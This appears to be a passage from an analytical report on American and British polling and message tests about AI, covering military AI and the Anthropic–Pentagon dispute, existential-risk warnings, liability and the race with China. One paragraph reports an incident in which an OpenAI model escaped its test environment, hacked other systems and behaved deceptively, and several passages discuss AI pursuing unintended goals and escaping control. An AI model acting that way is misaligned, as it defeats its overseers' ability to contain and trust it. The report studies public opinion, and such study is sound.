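Morning Consult conducted its February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on the 25th, two days before Trump's order. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) gives results by party for statements that stress different considerations.

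| What the wording stressed | Statement | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | A human should always have the final say on lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Reliability | AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| No human involved | "Very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves | 54% | 63% | 49% |
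| Errors | "Very concerned" about AI errors in military situations when no human can intervene | 54% | 61% | 51% |
| Military need | The US should research and develop the weapons to defend itself, even if it never deploys them | 71% | 72% | 79% |

The reliability wording drew about as much support as the wording on human decision, and equal shares of respondents held each of the two worries. But the items overlap too much to separate the arguments. The statement on reliability also mentions human oversight, and the worry about errors also mentions the absence of a human. The statement on military need is easy to accept alongside all the others because it does not require anyone to use the weapons. When Republicans had to choose, 48 per cent said the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and 34 per cent wanted them banned as too dangerous and unethical.

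The polls described here cannot be used to compare how persuasive the arguments are, because the same people answered every question in each poll. The 2022 experiment, in which a modest safety advantage won most people over to the autonomous drone, is much better evidence of how far accuracy can persuade people.

Other pollsters used different wording but did not test arguments either. In the March survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 per cent agreed that lethal decisions in war should involve "meaningful human judgment". Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, asked about the military using AI to select targets, and 51 per cent were opposed and 36 per cent in favour. The question did not specify whether a person would approve the targets, which may explain why fewer people objected.

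Quinnipiac also asked how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent a human alone and 81 per cent both. People seem to want a human involved even when they accept that the machine is better, at least when using both has no downside. In war, waiting for the human might have a downside, which the question did not cover.

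### Party loyalty and opinions of the company

The next table compares three polls that asked in some form whether a company may limit what the military does with its AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 adult citizens, and YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports the result. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 1,541 registered voters read short descriptions of both positions and then chose between Anthropic and Hegseth.

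| Poll | Choice offered | Company, all | Company, Democrats | Company, Republicans | Military, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 58% | 43% | 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict uses, or the military may use the tools as it wants | 44% | 64% | 24% | 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Anthropic or Hegseth | 47% | 78% | 14% | 31% |

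The partisan gap was 15 points in the first poll, 40 in the second and 64 in the third, but there had been no gap on whether a human should make the final decision. Many Republicans evidently agreed with the principle Anthropic invoked and still sided with the man who punished the company for insisting on it.

Some Republicans were probably following the president, who attacked Anthropic between the first poll and the second. Comparing the polls cannot prove this, because the pollsters used different questions and samples. Republicans may also have had their own reason. One told Change Research that a company with a government contract doesn't "get to dictate foreign policy". His objection would apply to any contractor, and his own example was a company that made forks. Part of the gap between the parties is about autonomous weapons themselves, since 35 per cent of Republicans in the February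 poll wanted the country to develop and deploy them, compared with 16 per cent of Democrats.

Party loyalty does not explain everyone's answer, since independents preferred Anthropic to Hegseth by 60 to 17 per cent. Before the dispute, the Program for Public Consultation had found that majorities in both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, so the agreement on human control did not depend on Anthropic's popularity.

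Affection for Anthropic explains even less of the public support. Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps on 28 February, but only 12 per cent of the people Morning Consult interviewed that week had heard a lot about the dispute. In the YouGov poll, support was stronger among people who distrusted AI. Those who expected it to harm society backed the companies' right to set limits by 52 to 18 per cent, while those who expected it to do good were split, 40 to 45.

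All of these figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic was defending limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), a release by a campaigning group that opposes warrantless surveillance, partly separates the two. Of 1,251 likely voters, 53 per cent said the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access to their AI for military operations. For analysing Americans' personal data, 66 per cent said the same, including a majority of Republicans. Some of Anthropic's supporters may therefore have cared more about their own data than about who picks targets.

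Wording could also favour the other side. In April, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked 1,120 citizens about a statement from the defence software company Palantir that Silicon Valley's engineers are obliged to help defend the nation. Of these, 52 per cent agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. A respondent could consistently agree with that statement, want a human to approve every strike and support Anthropic's limit.

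## Tests of messages about wider AI risks

The Americans who took sides between Anthropic and the Pentagon were judging particular uses of AI, but some campaigners warn the public about AI in general. They argue that it may take people's jobs or harm their children, and some argue that it may escape human control and kill everyone, which researchers call an existential risk. Critics say this last warning distracts from the harm AI already does.

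### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three preregistered experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

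The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential risk than in the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
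| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the May result for impact looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June, when there were more participants. The June p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

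Survey respondents can worry about two risks at once, but ministers and charitable foundations have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, therefore treats the effect of extinction warnings on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Some critics believe these warnings have increased hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the worry followed.

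### Which warnings make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They compared 18 messages on six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers are advocates who want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, and they work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

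Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

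This method ranks messages against each other without a control group, so even the lowest-ranked message may move people more than no message would. It also relies on people's own sense of what would move them, a weakness it shares with the Ipsos survey, in which opponents of autonomous weapons ticked their reasons. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

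One trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who wants more public pressure on AI companies, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The post also reports that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and that anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

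The index ranks the harms but does not show how many more people each one moved, so a score of 14 does not mean that extinction moved nobody. The Lab is not a campaign, but its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The Lab's result on extinction still agrees with that of Trippenbach and colleagues, even though the two tests used different methods in different countries. The tests also covered different lists of harms, and environmental damage, which ranked first in Britain, was not one of the six American themes.

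Even messages on a popular theme may not change what people believe. In March 2024, researchers told some Americans that AI could start replacing workers in many professions in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. One of the researchers, Anil Menon, concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn", according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

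Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) is more encouraging for campaigners, though the firm works for Democrats. It tested more than a thousand political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The tests measured support for a party, not views on AI. One script claimed that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years and promised replacement jobs at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that commissioned Morning Consult's February poll, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the 75 per cent figure had no credible basis. If so, the test shows little about how people would respond to an honest warning.

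### How catastrophe becomes believable

Many people already believe that AI could destroy humanity, though this is the warning that motivates them least. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 1,770 Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk of this in September 2026, after several people in the industry had publicly warned about AI. The two polls' questions differ too much to show a trend.

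AI has also become a more prominent worry. Blue Rose ranked it only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. By October 2026, Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change, according to a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The 2025 message tests may therefore understate how strongly people would respond to the same warnings now.

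Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest what makes a catastrophe seem plausible to listeners. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a research firm's advice on how to build support for AI safety rules, so it belongs with the advocates' evidence. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

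For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". But it also changed other parts of the script, and a few focus groups without a control group can't show how much of the difference came from the incident. The result is plausible because listeners could suspect the executives of promoting their products, while the incident had actually happened.

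A longer discussion can also raise people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among 89 people who answered the same survey before and after, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93 per cent already thought the risk should be a global priority, so the results are weak evidence of how a sceptical public would react.

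People can believe in a danger without considering it a priority. In one survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which was signed by AI scientists and executives. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23.4 per cent of the explanations from those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others argued that different threats were more imminent.

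Making the danger more concrete may help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with stories about AI risk in which the most compelling story had a single identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Extinction has no such victim yet, but people may imagine one. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read the warnings on her way home from taking her children to school and stopped in the street. Trippenbach and colleagues tested children and extinction as separate themes, and a message that combined them might do better than a warning about extinction alone.

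### What makes people reject a use of AI

The message tests compare harms, but they do not show whether people object to a use of AI because it is dangerous or for some other reason. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examined this by asking 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each participant was given 12 uses, ticked which of five qualities applied to each, and then rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7. About 70 people rated each use.

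The researchers then predicted the average acceptability of each use from the share of people who had ticked each quality. These predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation between uses. Predictions from risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent, so the other three qualities improved the predictions. For each quality, the next table gives the estimated difference in acceptability between a use that everyone ticked for it and one that nobody did, if the other four qualities were equal.

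| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| It is risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| It creates benefit to someone | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| It is dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| It is unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| It reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

For uses by organisations, the model predicts that acceptability will be about 0.26 points lower if ten more people in every hundred call a use unnatural, with all else equal. The predicted drop is about 0.10 points if ten more call it less accountable.

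These are correlations, and people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The qualities then explained 46.6 per cent of the variation, about half as much as before but still a large share. "Unnatural" remains a doubtful measure because it may mean little more than disapproval. The dignity scale in the 2022 drone experiment had the same defect, because it asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill.

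Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons was the least acceptable of the 100 uses, with an average rating of 1.31. But 94 per cent called it risky and only 8 per cent saw any benefit, so the rating does not show that people object to the delegation itself.

### Unreliable and misaligned systems

The counterpart of the accuracy argument is that AI systems are unreliable or misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Figures on the risk to civilians changed many people's choices in the weapons experiments, so evidence of dangerous failures should also be persuasive about AI in general. The focus groups fit that prediction, as does an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers got their tasks from either an algorithm or a human manager. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work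 with public* (2026) reports that working for the algorithm hardly affected people's views on the use of AI in government decisions, while factual information changed them significantly.

Support for safety is also high in principle. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89 per cent of 1,928 British adults surveyed in late 2025 agreed that nobody should roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Like the polls on human control of weapons, this measures agreement with a safeguard without stating any drawback beyond delay.

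The comparison between autonomous weapons and wider AI risks fails because only the weapons' errors can be counted. A drone can be compared with a human pilot, and each mistaken strike has victims. Nobody can give an error rate for AI systems that escape control and cause a catastrophe, and there is no human record to compare them with. Campaigners have to argue from small incidents to large ones, and a listener can be horrified by a small incident and still reject the conclusion about the larger risk.

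The argument may last longer than its military version, though, because better performance does not answer it. A drone that reliably recognises civilians no longer hits the wrong people, but an AI system with the wrong goals becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The public may miss this difference and take good everyday performance as proof of safety. Consistent with this, Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more of its uses (correlation 0.22).

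### Making companies pay

In the wider debate, the accountability argument becomes a demand that companies pay for the harm their systems do. The American drone experiments suggest that this will persuade few people, since participants who thought an autonomous drone would make it harder to hold anyone responsible chose it as often as others. Eriksson and colleagues' results partly support this. Reduced accountability was the weakest of the four objections to uses by organisations and made no detectable difference for personal uses.

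Company liability is popular. In Blue Rose's March survey of 6,594 Americans, 55 per cent said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, while 24 per cent preferred to let them profit as much as the market allows. Trump voters also favoured the first position, by 46 to 30 per cent. The question combines liability with a limit on profits, so some people may have chosen that answer because they dislike rich companies.

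Blame is easier to assign in the debate over wider AI risks than in the one over autonomous weapons. The philosophical problem with an autonomous weapon is that its commander and programmer may both be innocent of the harm it does, whereas an AI company is an obvious target and has money. If the Social Change Lab is right that anger makes people act, a campaign may do better with someone to blame. This is an inference, since the Lab compared kinds of harm, not messages with and without someone to blame.

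Liability is also a remedy, so it can weaken the case for refusing a technology. Britain accepts responsibility for its weapons and concludes that it needs no new treaty, and a company could similarly accept liability in exchange for permission to proceed. Nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone, so campaigners have to ask for preventive measures against that risk. Participants in the Engagious groups, even those who did not worry about catastrophe, supported several such measures, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Some liberals doubted that officials would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

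### Keeping the large decisions with people

The dignity argument corresponds to the claim that people should make the large decisions about how society runs, even if AI would make them better. From the weapons research, one would expect wide agreement with this principle, though much of it may give way once AI performs better than people, and little response to the word "dignity". The evidence on AI in general fits the expectation of wide agreement. Global Government Forum reported a late 2025 British poll in which almost three-quarters wanted limits or bans on certain uses of AI for ethical or social reasons, even where those uses would help the economy. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, also on British opinion, concludes that the deeper question for the public is "who gets to decide".

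Respondents in those surveys did not have to say what they would give up. Chan and Kurtis's planned trial, which covers AI judges as well as weapons, could show how much of the agreement extends beyond war.

Wording may matter as much here as it does for weapons. In the Engagious groups, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users did not think it was making them dumber. The claim that replaced it, that AI is "dehumanizing", scored much better, with slightly more support from liberals than from conservatives. Stop Killer Robots now uses similar language, and the result is some evidence that the idea appeals to people when campaigners avoid the abstract noun. But the script used the word for a current problem, alongside jobs and privacy, and participants may have been thinking of customer service or their children's friendships.

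An autonomous weapon raises the issue at one moment, when a machine selects a person to kill and a soldier could have decided instead. Outside war, people may hand over decisions gradually, as an official approves more and more of what a system recommends, and there may be no moment when anyone can object. The people who would otherwise decide are also less appealing than soldiers. In December 2025, 64 per cent of the Americans Blue Rose surveyed thought the country was rigged for the elite, and some of them might prefer a machine to the people now in charge.

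### The race with China

The argument about a race between countries to build advanced AI corresponds to the proliferation argument about weapons. If the results of experiments on weapons also apply to AI, news of a rival's progress will increase support for building the technology without reducing support for an agreement. Warnings about the race itself had at most a small effect in a 2018 experiment that was already about military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see AI as riskier slightly favour its military use, which also suggests that alarm need not lead to restraint.

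The evidence on AI in general shows less support for racing to stay ahead. Blue Rose asked whether the government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits companies' profits, or to helping American companies outcompete the world, even if they eliminate American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58 to 20 per cent, and Trump voters did so by 50 to 24. The wording ties competition to company profits and omits China and national security, so the result probably understates support for staying ahead in AI.

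The foreign threat came up more in the Engagious groups. Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if America restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. Similarly, many Americans can favour both autonomous weapons and a treaty against them.

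A government can answer a rival's weapons with its own, but it cannot protect its citizens that way from an AI system that no country controls, because winning the race might only mean building that system first. Campaigners who warn about such systems can therefore answer the argument for racing in a way that opponents of autonomous weapons cannot, but this works only on people who already believe that loss of control is possible. Other people may find an AI race more attractive than an arms race, since the winner also expects better medicine and faster growth.

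### Models from other campaigns

People planning campaigns about AI in general have mostly looked for models in movements other than the one against killer robots. The Social Change Lab set out to study nuclear technology, genetically modified organisms and biotechnology. Trippenbach and colleagues point to environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one cause. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of teenager Molly Russell and her father's campaign about harmful content on Instagram.

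These writers hope that a narrow, popular cause will lead to rules with a wider use. For instance, after suicides linked to chatbots, a parliament might require safety tests, independent audits and company liability, which could also help prevent catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

Rosert and Sauer feared a similarly narrow result from the civilian-protection argument. The Geneva talks also show that a majority can be blocked when decisions require consensus. This problem applies fully to any treaty on advanced AI that states negotiate by consensus, but less to national laws, because a parliament can regulate AI companies by majority vote without Russia's consent.

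The LessWrong post addresses the objection that public pressure often fails, as it has on American gun control. It answers that AI divides people by wealth more than by party. Polls offer some support for this, but people split by party over the Anthropic dispute, even though supporters of both parties wanted human control of lethal force.

He also reports that ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Sharkey similarly expected arguments about weapons to work differently on politicians, lawyers and the public. The ControlAI case has no comparison group, so another message might have persuaded just as many. It is still a reason not to drop extinction merely because it scores badly with the public.
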